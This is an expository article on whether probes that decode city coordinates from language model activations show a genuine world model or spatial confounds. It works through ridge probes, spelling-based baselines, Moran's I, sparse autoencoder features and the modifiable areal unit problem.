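# Telling world models from spatial confounds in language model probes

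## What a coordinate probe shows and what a world model would require

Large language models learn mainly from text, by repeatedly predicting the next word. Yet a simple regression can estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the numbers a model computes while processing the city's name. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) makes the best-known case that this is evidence of a world model, meaning an internal representation of the things that text describes, as opposed to a large store of learned patterns in which words go together. Other researchers point to simpler explanations. Many things, such as temperature and the endings of town names, vary smoothly over the Earth's surface, and a regression that picks up any of them can produce something that looks like a map.

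Researchers use the same method to argue that models represent truth, emotion or the position of pieces on a game board. Coordinates are a good test case for it because anyone can look up the right answers and spatial statisticians have long dealt with misleading maps.

### From a name to a point on the map

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that 97% of the place names in its main dataset span more than one token with the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. In Llama-2, a family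 of models that Meta released in 2023, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest, and none of these numbers is labeled.

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of a name is the first that can reflect the whole name. Gurnee and Tegmark collected this activation at every layer for every place in their datasets.

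A probe is a simple model that predicts some property from activations. Write $A$ for the table of activations, with one row per place, and $Y$ for the table of true latitudes and longitudes. Ridge regression, the probe in question here, looks for a table of weights $W$ that brings $AW$ close to $Y$:

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W \|Y-AW\|_2^2+\lambda\|W\|_2^2=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term adds up the squared errors. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a regression with thousands of numbers per place can easily fit chance patterns in the training places. Gurnee and Tegmark choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training set. They try several values and keep the one that best predicts training places left out of the fit. The finished probe only multiplies each number in a new activation by a fixed weight and sums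 the results, once for latitude and once for longitude.

The score comes from places that the probe never saw in training. Held-out $R^2$ compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average coordinate $\bar y$ every time:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing the mean goes below zero.

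The denominator of $R^2$ depends on how widely the places are scattered. When they are spread over the whole planet, even a large error lowers $R^2$ only slightly. Barenholtz trained a probe on Llama-2-7B that reached an $R^2$ of about 0.9 on nearly 6,000 unseen places, yet half of its predictions missed by more than 750 km, about the distance from London to Zurich. With errors that large, a probe for places within one country would score poorly.

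Longitude is also circular. Fiji and Samoa, neighbours in the Pacific, have longitudes some 350 degrees apart, so a straight-line regression treats them as opposite ends of the Earth. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a stronger correlation for longitude (r = 0.931) when the count does not start from the lowest value, and offers this as a hint that the model captures the loop. The standard probe cannot represent the loop even if the model does.

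### The claim under test

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled three sets of places. The world set has 39,585 cities, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They kept only places whose English Wikipedia article drew at least 5,000 views over three years, to exclude those that would rarely appear in a model's training text. The United States set has 29,997 entries. Some come from the same filtered source, and the rest are mostly counties, cities and postal codes from census data, with the smallest removed. The New York set has 19,838 points of interest from the city's open data, including schools, churches, bridges and public housing, with no page-view filter.

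These choices shape what a probe can find. English Wikipedia covers the English-speaking world more heavily, and the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country. About a quarter of the world names also included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The authors rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read its answer off the token "Iowa". The model still processes that token before it reaches the last one.

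They then trained probes on every layer of three sizes of Llama-2 and six of Pythia. The table gives held-out $R^2$ for the Llama models at 60% of their depth, using either a linear probe or a small neural network.

| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-7B | nonlinear | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
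| Llama-2-13B | nonlinear | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| Llama-2-70B | nonlinear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

The nonlinear probe performs barely better than the linear one, which suggests that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover whatever location information they hold. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that nonlinear probes brought no significant improvement for any of the models it tested that process images.

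Probe accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This is evidence against the idea that the coordinates are already stored in the vectors for individual tokens, though later layers have also had the chance to combine names that are split into several tokens. Probes were more accurate on larger models. They were also much more accurate on the Llama models than on the Pythia models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made little difference to the probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably reduced it.

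Their conclusion is more modest than the paper's reputation suggests. They write that modern models "possess basic ingredients of a world model", but that such representations would not on their own amount to a causal, working model of the world. They "conjecture, but do not show" that these ingredients underlie a fuller model.

Barenholtz reproduced the world figures with freshly extracted activations, getting 0.87 for Llama-2-7B on world places, against the published 0.88, and 0.74 for Pythia-2.8B. But these are the same models as before, several generations behind what people use at the end of 2026. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), which fits curved features to more than 17,000 of the United States places, also uses Llama-2-7B.

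Studies of newer models have mostly addressed related but different questions. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, probed Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters for relations between British electoral wards, such as "west of" or "close to". Most of the models encoded these relations in a way that generalised to new wordings and regions, but the Mistral models consistently did worse. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, probed GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B only after further training on property descriptions from Los Angeles and London, so their probes provide little evidence about the geography that models learn from ordinary training.

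The activations of commercial models are not public, so outsiders can only study these models by asking them questions. *GPSBench* (2026) tests whether models can match coordinates to places. Gemini-2.5-Pro got the country right 96.5% of the time and the city 23.0%; the figures for GPT-5.1 were 81.1% and 12.9%. Either a model that had learned countries and little else or one with a roughly accurate but imprecise map would produce this gap, since there are far more cities than countries to confuse.

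### How much of the score comes free

Place names contain clues to location. "Iowa's Dallas County" includes its state, and endings like "-shire" or "-ville" narrow the possibilities considerably. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted coordinates without a language model, using only the counts of two-, three- and four-letter sequences in each name. These predictions reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 on the world set, 0.46 on the United States and 0.33 on New York.

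Garg treats this as a floor and asks what share of the remaining distance to a perfect score the published probes cover:

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{1-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

For Llama-2-70B on world places, that gives (0.911 − 0.61) / 0.39, or 77%. The range across the world and United States sets is 63% to 77%, so the activations clearly carry more locational information than the letters do. For New York, however, the floor has a confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the best published score of 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark took their largest model's improvement on New York as a sign that bigger models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Based on Garg's figures, the 0.36 score could come entirely from borough names and street numbers in the strings.

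The score of 0.91 should be compared with the floor of 0.61, not with zero. The floor has some advantage because Garg uses nonlinear predictors for it, while the published probes are linear. The floor also does not show that Llama-2 itself relies on spelling.

### Three claims in one result

People who cite the coordinate result often conflate three claims: that an analyst can decode location from the activations, that the activations arrange places as a map does, and that the model uses this arrangement when it produces text. The first could be true without the second, and the first two could be true without the third.

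Lyon, which is about 110 km from Geneva and more than 500 km from Lille, helps to separate three claims. If a probe can place Lyon in roughly the right part of Europe, location is decodable. If the activations are arranged as a map, Lyon should be closer to Geneva than to Lille along the directions that encode position, even though Lille is also French. And if the model uses the map, shifting Lyon's activation along those directions should change what the model writes about which cities are nearby. Here, "internal map" means a representation that encodes where places lie relative to one another, not just which group they belong to, and that the model can use.

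Gurnee and Tegmark saw the gap between decoding and mapping themselves, and stated it as a problem for their own result. Suppose the model has nothing except a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, "is in France", "is in Kenya" and so on, each with its own direction $u_c$ at right angles to all the others. A place in country $c$ then has an activation of $u_c$ plus unrelated material. Now let the probe use the weights

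$$w=\sum_c \phi_c\,u_c$$

where $\phi_c$ is the average latitude of country $c$. Multiply this by the activation of any French place and every term drops out except France's, leaving the average latitude of France. The probe puts each place at the centre of its country, and plotted on a page the predictions look like a world map with the countries in the right positions.

The model in this example does not encode that France is nearer to Spain than to Kenya. The probe learned that from the coordinates in its training labels. If we swap the latitudes of France and Kenya in the labels, the same procedure fits the false coordinates just as well as the true ones. The example is relevant to real probes, because a country-mean predictor that Barenholtz gave only the true country of each place scores higher than the Llama-2 probes.

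Gurnee and Tegmark tried to rule this out by leaving whole countries out of training. They read the outcome as weak evidence that the model has something better than features marking which country a place is in, but granted that a hierarchy of such features could still explain it. They guess that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a blend of the nearest ones. That mesh would count as an internal map if the blending follows distance, but only as a finer set of region markers if it follows borders.

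They offer a second piece of evidence for a map. When they compressed the activations to the few directions along which places differ most, the probe got much of the ordering right (which places lie further north or east) before it got the actual degrees right. They infer that position must be among the main things that vary between activations. This inference is loose, because a model that sorted places by continent or language would also have those groupings among its main directions, and the groupings would also put places roughly in order.

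### What would count as a world model

The term has no universally accepted definition, as *Beyond World Models* (2025) notes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer one that experimenters can test. They start with the world $W$ and an observation process $\alpha$ that turns it into input data $X$. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the data into activations $Z$, and the second part, $f_2$, turns those into outputs. The activations contain a world model $M$ if some simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, recovers from them the same thing that one would get by describing the world directly:

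$$\varphi_1=g\circ f_1\circ\alpha$$

Here $\varphi_1$ is the direct description, for instance looking up a city's coordinates in an atlas.

This alone is easy to satisfy. Even a linear probe on the network with only country flags returns rough coordinates. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add three conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. It is "emergent" only if it is not already part of the output the task requires. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it predictably, which researchers can check by changing the representation and observing what the network does.

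They use the coordinate result as their example of a claim that has not yet met the first of these conditions. Statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a network fed such statistics might only be passing that model along. They write that "more work would be needed" to call Gurnee and Tegmark's finding a learned world model. How much is left to learn depends on what counts as the input. If it is the bare name, the relevant comparison is Garg's spelling floor, which the activations beat on the world set, but the comparison with word statistics is harder to pass.

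None of the three conditions tests whether the activations have the shape of a map. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) examine shape directly in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, though in vision models. They worry that decoding is easy when activations have many dimensions. In a simulation, they scattered points over a square, converted each point into 256 wavy functions of its position, and fed these into an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the positions almost perfectly.

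A second regression ran in the reverse direction, predicting activations from positions. Position explained 99% of the variation in activations in a network trained under the right pressure, but about 20% in the random network. The random network held the square of positions inside a large crumpled surface, and the probe had found a projection in which the square looked flat.

This lesson transfers to language models only in part. The random network's inputs were already smooth functions of position, and place names are not. The backward test would also be too strict here, because an activation for "Lyon" has to carry much besides location, so a good map might account for only a small share of the variation. The warning about the decoder still applies. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) tests a decoder that has to keep track of the state of the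 world in simple synthetic stories. The decoder was 98.1% accurate with activations from Qwen2.5-7B and 98.5% accurate with the input vectors for the words of the current sentence, which the language model had not processed. It did well without the language model's processing because the decoder could do the tracking itself. A linear probe is far weaker than that decoder, but the country flags show that it can still supply the layout of the continents.

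### Confounding and the rival explanations

In a primary school, the children with the largest feet read best because they are older and have had more lessons. Anyone who leaves out age could wrongly conclude that bigger feet improve reading. Age is a confounder, a third quantity that moves with both of the others and produces the link between them. Spatial confounding is the same problem on a map, where the confounder is an unmeasured quantity whose geographic pattern resembles that of the thing under study.

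Each rival explanation of the coordinate result replaces age with something else. Populous regions and common names are unevenly spread over the globe, so a probe might pick up how prominent or familiar a place is and turn that into a rough position. It might pick up climate, language or wealth, all of which change gradually from one region to the next. The choice of geographic unit could account for much of the score, because sorting places into the right countries is enough for a high $R^2$ on a world map and tells us little about the layout within any country. Ordinary word statistics could also produce the result. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that, for an idealised grid of places, coordinates are linearly decodable from simple word vectors when the rate at which two names occur together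 depends only on the distance between them. Finally, a probe tested on a random selection of places may score well by giving each one an answer close to its neighbours', because nearby places are alike in many ways and most test places have close neighbours in the training set.

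## Measuring spatial autocorrelation in activations

A coordinate probe is trained on true latitudes and longitudes, so the layout it produces can come from those labels rather than from the activations. A geographer might instead take one number from each place's activation, plot it on a map without fitting a probe, and check whether neighbouring places have similar values. But any difference between regions can make neighbours' values similar, including a difference in the words that the experimenter put in the prompt.

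In 1970 the geographer Waldo Tobler proposed that all things are related, but near ones more closely than far ones. Geographers call this the first law of geography, though it has many exceptions. Spatial autocorrelation is this tendency in a particular set of values. r-spatial's *Measures of Spatial Autocorrelation* explains that when it is present, one can predict the value at a place from the values at its neighbours. A thousand such places therefore carry less information than a thousand independent observations.

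### Moran's I

To measure spatial autocorrelation, one must first decide which places count as neighbours. The answers go into a spatial weights matrix, a table with a row and a column for every place. In the simplest version, the entry $w_{ij}$ is 1 if place $j$ is a neighbour of place $i$ and 0 otherwise, and no place is its own neighbour. Write $z_i$ for the amount by which the value at place $i$ lies above or below the average of all places. Moran's I, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, compares each $z_i$ with those of the neighbouring places:

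$$I=\frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,z_i z_j}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of places. The product $z_i z_j$ is positive when two neighbours are both above average or both below it, and negative when one is above and the other below. Dividing by the number of links and by the overall variation makes the index independent of the units.

Take eight towns along a road. The first four are in region A and have the value 1, and the other four are in region B and have the value 0. Each town's neighbours are the towns next to it. Of the seven adjacent pairs, six match and one, at the border, does not. The average is 0.5, so each matching pair contributes 0.25 and the border pair −0.25. Counted in both directions, as the formula requires, the products add up to 2.5. The squared deviations add up to 2 and there are 14 entries of 1 in the matrix, so

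$$I=\frac{8}{14}\times\frac{2.5}{2}=0.71$$

This is a high score for a value that only labels the region. The value doesn't distinguish a town at region A's border from one at the far end of the road.

If the values are instead 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1, they track position along the whole road, and Moran's I is again 0.71. The table shows how both results change with a wider definition of neighbours.

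| Neighbours of a town | Pairs compared | I for the region label | I for the steady slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns next to it | 7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Up to two towns away | 13 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Up to three towns away | 18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| All other towns | 28 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

Within each column, only the weights change, and researchers choose them in very different ways. *Spatial evidence that language change is not neutral* (2020), which maps dialect features, uses the six nearest neighbours of each survey location. *ndscape* (2026), which maps alternative ways of building a classifier, uses 50. *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) describes linking all pairs closer than a fixed distance, for a study of word choice in letters to newspapers. A cut-off such as "I of at least 0.3" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the weights.

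When values at $n$ places have no spatial pattern, Moran's $I$ averages $-1/(n-1)$. This is slightly negative because a place is never its own neighbour, and if one place is above the mean, the others average slightly below it. The average is −0.14 for eight places and practically zero for ten thousand.

A permutation test shows whether an observed value could easily have arisen by chance. It keeps the places where they are, shuffles the values among them and recalculates I. There are 70 ways to distribute four 1s and four 0s along the road, and only two of them, with all the 1s at one end, reach 0.71, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With more places there are too many arrangements to list, so researchers draw a sample. *ndscape* uses 999 shuffles and reports $p=(m+1)/1000$, where $m$ is the number of shuffles with an I at least as high as that of the real data.

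*A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* points out that Moran's I can miss strong dependence on location if the relationship is not simple or exists only in a few hot spots, so a low score does not prove that the activations are independent of location.

Local Moran's I finds such spots by giving each place its own score:

$$I_i=\frac{z_i}{\frac1n\sum_k z_k^2}\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_j$$

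Analysts usually rescale the weights so that each place's weights add up to 1, which makes the sum an average over its neighbours. On the road with the region label, the six towns away from the border score 1, and the two at the border score 0 because their neighbours' values cancel out. The mean of the eight scores, 0.75, is the global index with these weights. A high value among high neighbours marks a "high-high" cluster, a low value among low neighbours marks a "low-low" cluster, and a high value among low neighbours, or the reverse, marks an outlier.

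### Neurons that follow regions

*Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) applied these tools to language models. It used populated places from GeoNames, a free gazetteer: 6,294 in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in the states of New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania. The Italian places all have more than 500 inhabitants, while the other two sets include any place with a recorded population. Moran's I does not account for population, so a hamlet counts as much as London.

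Many of the place names are ambiguous. Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo, and there is a Liverpool in New York State and a Verona in New Jersey. Every prompt therefore included a larger unit, as in "Verona, New Jersey". This was the state for American places, the province for Italian places, and England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland for British places.

They ran the prompts through Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers, and recorded the activations at an early layer, a middle layer and the last layer (7, 15 and 31, counting from zero). Each activation has 4,096 numbers, which they call neurons. They averaged each neuron over all the tokens in the prompt, so the region's name contributes to the average as well as the place's.

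Of the 12,288 neurons in the three layers, 1,841 (15%) had a Moran's I of at least 0.3 with p below 0.01. De Sabbata and colleagues calculated global Moran's I separately for each of the three areas, to see whether a neuron's activations were spatially autocorrelated in at least one. With thousands of places per area, chance alone would hardly ever produce a score of 0.3. But they do not state which places they treated as neighbours, so the 15% is hard to compare with other results.

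The maps of individual neurons are more informative than the count. At layer 7, the neuron with the second-highest autocorrelation has very high values throughout New York State and Northern Ireland, both of which the prompts name. Its values also rise steadily from northern to southern Italy. A neuron at layer 15 shows much the same pattern. Another neuron at that layer has high values in East Anglia and the East Midlands and low values in London, Birmingham, Manchester, New York City and Philadelphia. At layer 31, the neuron with the highest autocorrelation again mostly separates the units named in the prompts. Its values are high for New York State and Northern Ireland, low for Pennsylvania, generally low for Great Britain, and patchy across Italian provinces.

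Clusters on these maps were outlined using local Moran's I, this time with the three areas pooled, so "high" and "low" are relative to an average over two languages. A neuron that reacts to Italian-looking text would show most of Italy as one cluster without distinguishing any two Italian towns. Local Moran's I also involves a separate test for each of the 20,343 places. At a threshold of 0.01, about 200 places would pass by chance for a neuron with no spatial pattern, unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

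### What the sparse autoencoder adds

The same neuron can activate strongly for both Northern Ireland and southern Italy, which makes it hard to say what it represents. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixed signals. An encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and sets all but some of the largest to zero. A decoder reconstructs the original activation from the remaining features, and training adjusts both to make the reconstruction accurate. Because each input can use only a limited number of features, each feature tends to respond to one recurring pattern.

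De Sabbata and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer 15 activations for their own set of places, expanding 4,096 neurons into 32,768 features. They tried limits of 1,024 to 8,192 active features per place and chose 2,048 because of its final training loss. Some of the features are much easier to describe than the neurons. One is high in Wales, one throughout southern Italy and nowhere else, and one in several large cities, including New York, Philadelphia, London, Manchester and Milan. Another is high in both north-eastern Italy and north-western England. They suggest that the connection is the shared history of Venice and Liverpool as ports, but add that the feature is not high in Genoa, which has a comparable history.

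Only 67 features, or 0.2%, met the same two criteria for autocorrelation as the neurons, but 99.53% of the features were zero for every place in the study. The 67 make up about 44% of the roughly 154 remaining features, whereas 15% of the neurons met the criteria. The paper interprets the 0.2% as evidence that geographical information is sparse and diffuse in the model, but the figure is that low only because it includes tens of thousands of features that were zero throughout.

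The dead features also raise doubts about the autoencoder. The limit of 2,048 active features per place should force features to specialise, but with only 154 live features, it had no effect by the end of training. The autoencoder has about 268 million weights in its two main matrices and was trained on 20,343 prompts. De Sabbata and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and write that the decomposition needs more work.

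Even an autoencoder that works properly can produce autocorrelated features without having learned anything about geography. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) showed this in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, using vectors that summarise satellite images, not text. They compared a normal sparse autoencoder with one whose decoder kept its random starting weights. They averaged each feature over small patches of land and calculated Moran's I across 1,500 patches, using the eight nearest patches as neighbours. The median was 0.22 for the trained version and 0.21 for the one with the random decoder, both on AlphaEarth, a set of satellite vectors from Google, and on a second set, Tessera.

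Training made the copies much more accurate. On AlphaEarth, the trained version left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the random version. The satellite vectors vary smoothly across the land, and any features computed from them will inherit some of that smoothness. Finding out how many of the 67 Mistral features are smooth for the same reason would require running the same comparison on Mistral.

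Setting values to zero can also inflate Moran's I by creating contiguous patches of zeros, as *TopoLM* (2024) warns when applying the index to language model units arranged on an artificial sheet. Sparse features could be affected in the same way, since they are zero for most places by design. But other effects can be stronger. On AlphaEarth, Benson and colleagues found a median Moran's I of 0.65 for the raw dimensions, well above that of any sparse autoencoder.

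### Shared words in the prompt

The null hypothesis in the Mistral study was that a place's activations are unrelated to those of its neighbours. Rejecting it shows that some spatial pattern exists, but not what causes it. The prompts are an obvious possible cause, because every place in New Jersey had the words "New Jersey" in its prompt.

How much autocorrelation can this produce? Suppose a neuron's average for place $i$ in region $r$ is the sum of a regional part $c_r$, due to the region's name, and a private part $e_i$ with no spatial pattern at all. If neighbours almost always belong to the same region, they have $c_r$ in common and nothing else, and

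$$I\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

The index is then the share of the variance that lies between regions. A neuron passes the 0.3 threshold once the region's name accounts for about 30% of its variation. Averaging over tokens makes this threshold easy to reach. If the place and region names take two tokens each, the region's tokens make up half of the average. These tokens are the same for every place in the region, although their activations differ because the model mixes in the preceding place name.

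De Sabbata and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that the state and province names should make values within an area somewhat similar, and that the interesting cases would be clusters at a different scale from the named units. Their answer is therefore the patterns that cross or subdivide those units.

East Anglia and the East Midlands make the best case. Every English prompt ended in "England", so that word cannot explain differences between parts of England, but spelling might. Place names ending in "-by" and "-thorpe" are concentrated in the parts of England that Vikings settled, including the East Midlands, and Garg has already used letter counts to show how much a name's spelling can reveal about its location.

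Southern Italy is harder to judge. The prompts never mention the south, so the model must have something that links the southern provinces to one another. But it could be responding to the province names alone. "Cosenza" and "Lecce" both often appear in text about the south, and each occurs in the prompts for every town in its province. If the model is using only these names, the evidence comes from roughly a hundred province names, not 9,959 towns, and it doesn't show where the model places a town within its province.

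The large-city pattern also crosses regional borders, but a city's size doesn't indicate where it is. Large cities also have the most familiar names, which tend to take fewer tokens. A shorter name gives the region's words a larger share of the average, so the averaging alone could set large cities apart from their surroundings.

### Taking the region out

The simplest remedy is to average activations over the place name alone. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so in "Verona, New Jersey" the activations at the tokens of "Verona" are the same as they would be without the state. However, this makes the name ambiguous again, because nothing before the state identifies which Verona is meant. Restricting the analysis to names that occur only once would avoid most of this ambiguity.

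Removing a region's name from the prompt does not remove the place name's association with that region. Barenholtz found evidence of such associations in static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with. Removing the directions that correspond to country names harmed a coordinate probe more than removing those of comparable random words. A model given only "Otranto" may still process it much like other names from southern Italy, because of associations it learned rather than a region name the experimenter put in the prompt.

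Swapping the province is a more direct test of the southern Italy feature. Otranto is in the province of Lecce, in the far south-east, but an experimenter could give the model "Otranto, Cuneo", which names a province in the north-west. If the feature drops to its northern level, it was responding to the province, whereas if it stays high, it was responding to the town's name. Mixed results would be hard to interpret, since the model might reasonably treat the false pair as an obscure northern village.

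A third approach keeps the same prompts but changes the permutation test. The analyst shuffles values only among places in the same region, rather than among all places. Every shuffle preserves the differences between regions, so the original arrangement differs noticeably from the shuffled ones only if the values follow a spatial pattern within regions.

In the example of the road with eight towns, the region label is 1 throughout region A and 0 throughout region B, so shuffling within regions changes nothing. Every shuffle scores 0.71, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 1. For the steady slope, there are 576 ways to shuffle within the two regions, and 50 of them score at least 0.71, which gives a p-value of 0.09. Four towns per region are too few for a firm result, but the test gives different p-values for two patterns that had identical scores in the ordinary calculation. It would be much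 more powerful on Italian provinces, most of which have dozens of towns or more. De Sabbata and colleagues released their data in May 2025 with a link to their code, so others can try the test.

This test ignores differences between regions, so it would miss the southern Italy pattern if all the towns in a province had similar values. It therefore complements the swap rather than replacing it. It also counts any pattern within a region, whatever the cause. Shuffling within all of England would do nothing to rule out spelling as the explanation for the East Midlands. Shuffling within counties would remove more of any effect of spelling, but also more of any real map. This is one form of the modifiable areal unit problem, in which the result depends on the areas chosen.

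### From activations to descriptions of London

Few later studies have applied spatial statistics to a language model's activations for place names. De Sabbata has since become more cautious about the evidence. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) write that probes and sparse autoencoders can provide only preliminary evidence, and they turn to experiments that alter activations and measure the effect on the output.

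Chu and colleagues clustered the internal states of their specially trained models and mapped the clusters onto Los Angeles and London. They report patterns consistent with spatial organisation. However, the models' input was itself a location, given as coordinates, a grid cell or a similar code. Neighbouring places therefore had related inputs in several of the versions tested, much as towns in New Jersey did in the Mistral study.

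The clearest example of shuffling within regions comes from a study of longer texts, *A graph-based community detection approach for identifying the semantic neighbourhoods*. Shingleton, Bıçakçı and colleagues (2026) collected 40,346 descriptions of Airbnb listings in London. They converted each into a vector with E5-Mistral-7B, a model built for comparing texts, and sorted the vectors into 61 clusters without using the listings' locations. On a map, the clusters showed considerable spatial structure.

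The next test was whether the clusters match an area's social make-up, as classified from census data, beyond what its borough already reveals. The measure runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect agreement). Borough and text cluster together scored 0.189. Across 1,000 shuffles of the labels within boroughs, the average score was 0.148, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Borough plus a meaningless label is therefore enough to produce most of the score. Comparing the score with zero, as is conventional, would have attributed all of it to the text.

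The remaining gap of 0.041 is many times larger than the random variation between shuffles, but it does not measure exactly what the text adds. The shuffled labels came from a different grouping of the same listings, which used location and may behave differently under shuffling. To reduce noise, all listings in a small hexagonal cell were also given the same social classification, which makes close neighbours more alike. And hosts often say where their property is, so the clusters could match neighbourhoods simply because the descriptions name the same streets, parks and stations.

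In a companion paper, *Emergent Spatio-Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Shingleton, Bıçakçı and colleagues (2026) removed the explicit geographic references and could still locate listings approximately, using a small additional network that sharpens the spatial signal in the vectors. The result suggests that descriptions contain indirect clues to location, such as the kind of housing or nightlife on offer, and that a trained network can detect them. It is weaker evidence that the vectors were arranged like a map before that network was added.

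## How the choice of geographic unit changes the result

The test on the London listings shuffled labels within boroughs. Shuffling within postcode districts instead would probably have given a different score for the same descriptions. This is the modifiable areal unit problem again, which arises because someone has to choose both the size and the boundaries of the areas. Manley (2006), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Phenomenon*, repeats an old complaint that there is no "spatial equivalent to the day, month, or year".

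The problem is easy to miss with coordinate probes because nobody averages the data by country before fitting the probe. Differences between countries still dominate the score, since they account for most of the worldwide variation in latitude and longitude.

### The same data in different areas

Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, distinguishes two effects. The scale effect appears when small areas merge into larger ones. In the 2000 census, Washington, D.C. had 433 block groups nested inside 188 tracts. The correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents was 0.28 across block groups and 0.32 across tracts. The zoning effect appears when boundaries move but the number of areas stays about the same. The US Census Bureau divides the country into nine divisions and the Environmental Protection Agency into ten regions, so averages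 of the same data will differ between the two sets of areas.

Both effects come from averaging. Merging areas erases the differences within each larger area and keeps only the differences between the larger areas. If the areas merged together had identical values, nothing would change.

The best-known demonstration uses data from Iowa's 99 counties. In 1979 the geographers Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor, who named the problem, compared each county's Republican share of the vote in the 1968 congressional elections with its share of residents over sixty. Across counties, the correlation was 0.35. They then merged the counties into larger areas at twelve scales, from 6 areas to 72, and recalculated the correlation for 10,000 groupings at each scale. Reynolds (1998), in *The Modifiable Area Unit Problem*, reports that the range of correlations widened as the number of areas fell. With 6 or 12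 areas, almost any correlation was possible, even though the underlying data were the same.

Reynolds also gives a range of −0.967 to 0.995 for 48 groups whose counties did not have to be adjacent. Random merging is unlikely to have produced such extremes. In a later chapter of the thesis, *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, Reynolds repeats the experiment with invented data on the same county map, with the same correlation and matching levels of spatial autocorrelation. The table shows the results of 1,000 random mergers at each scale, for a pair of variables Reynolds picked because it was among the most extreme.

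| Number of areas | Lowest correlation | Mean | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 20 | −0.26 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 10 | −0.76 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The much wider range for 48 groups probably came from a deliberate search for extreme groupings. If so, it shows how far an analyst could shift the result by choosing the groups on purpose, whereas the table shows how much the result might vary by chance. Even that chance variation is large enough to worry anyone working with ten areas.

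A related mistake is the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from data about areas. The sociologist William Robinson gave the standard example in 1950. Across individuals in the US, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was +0.12, so immigrants were somewhat less literate than other residents. Across states, the correlation was −0.53, because immigrants tended to live in states where literacy was high.

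A high score for predicting coordinates on a world map is mostly evidence that the probe puts places in roughly the right countries. It doesn't show that the model locates individual towns correctly, for instance that it places Lyon nearer to Geneva than to Lille.

### How much of the map is countries

To separate the two, write $y_i$ for the latitude of place $i$, $\bar y$ for the average over all places, and $\bar y_c$ for the average over the $n_c$ places in country $c$. The total variation splits exactly into a part between countries and a part within them:

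$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2=\sum_c n_c(\bar y_c-\bar y)^2+\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}(y_i-\bar y_c)^2$$

The between-country share, written $\eta^2$, is the first term on the right divided by the total. Barenholtz calculated it for the world places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset and got 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

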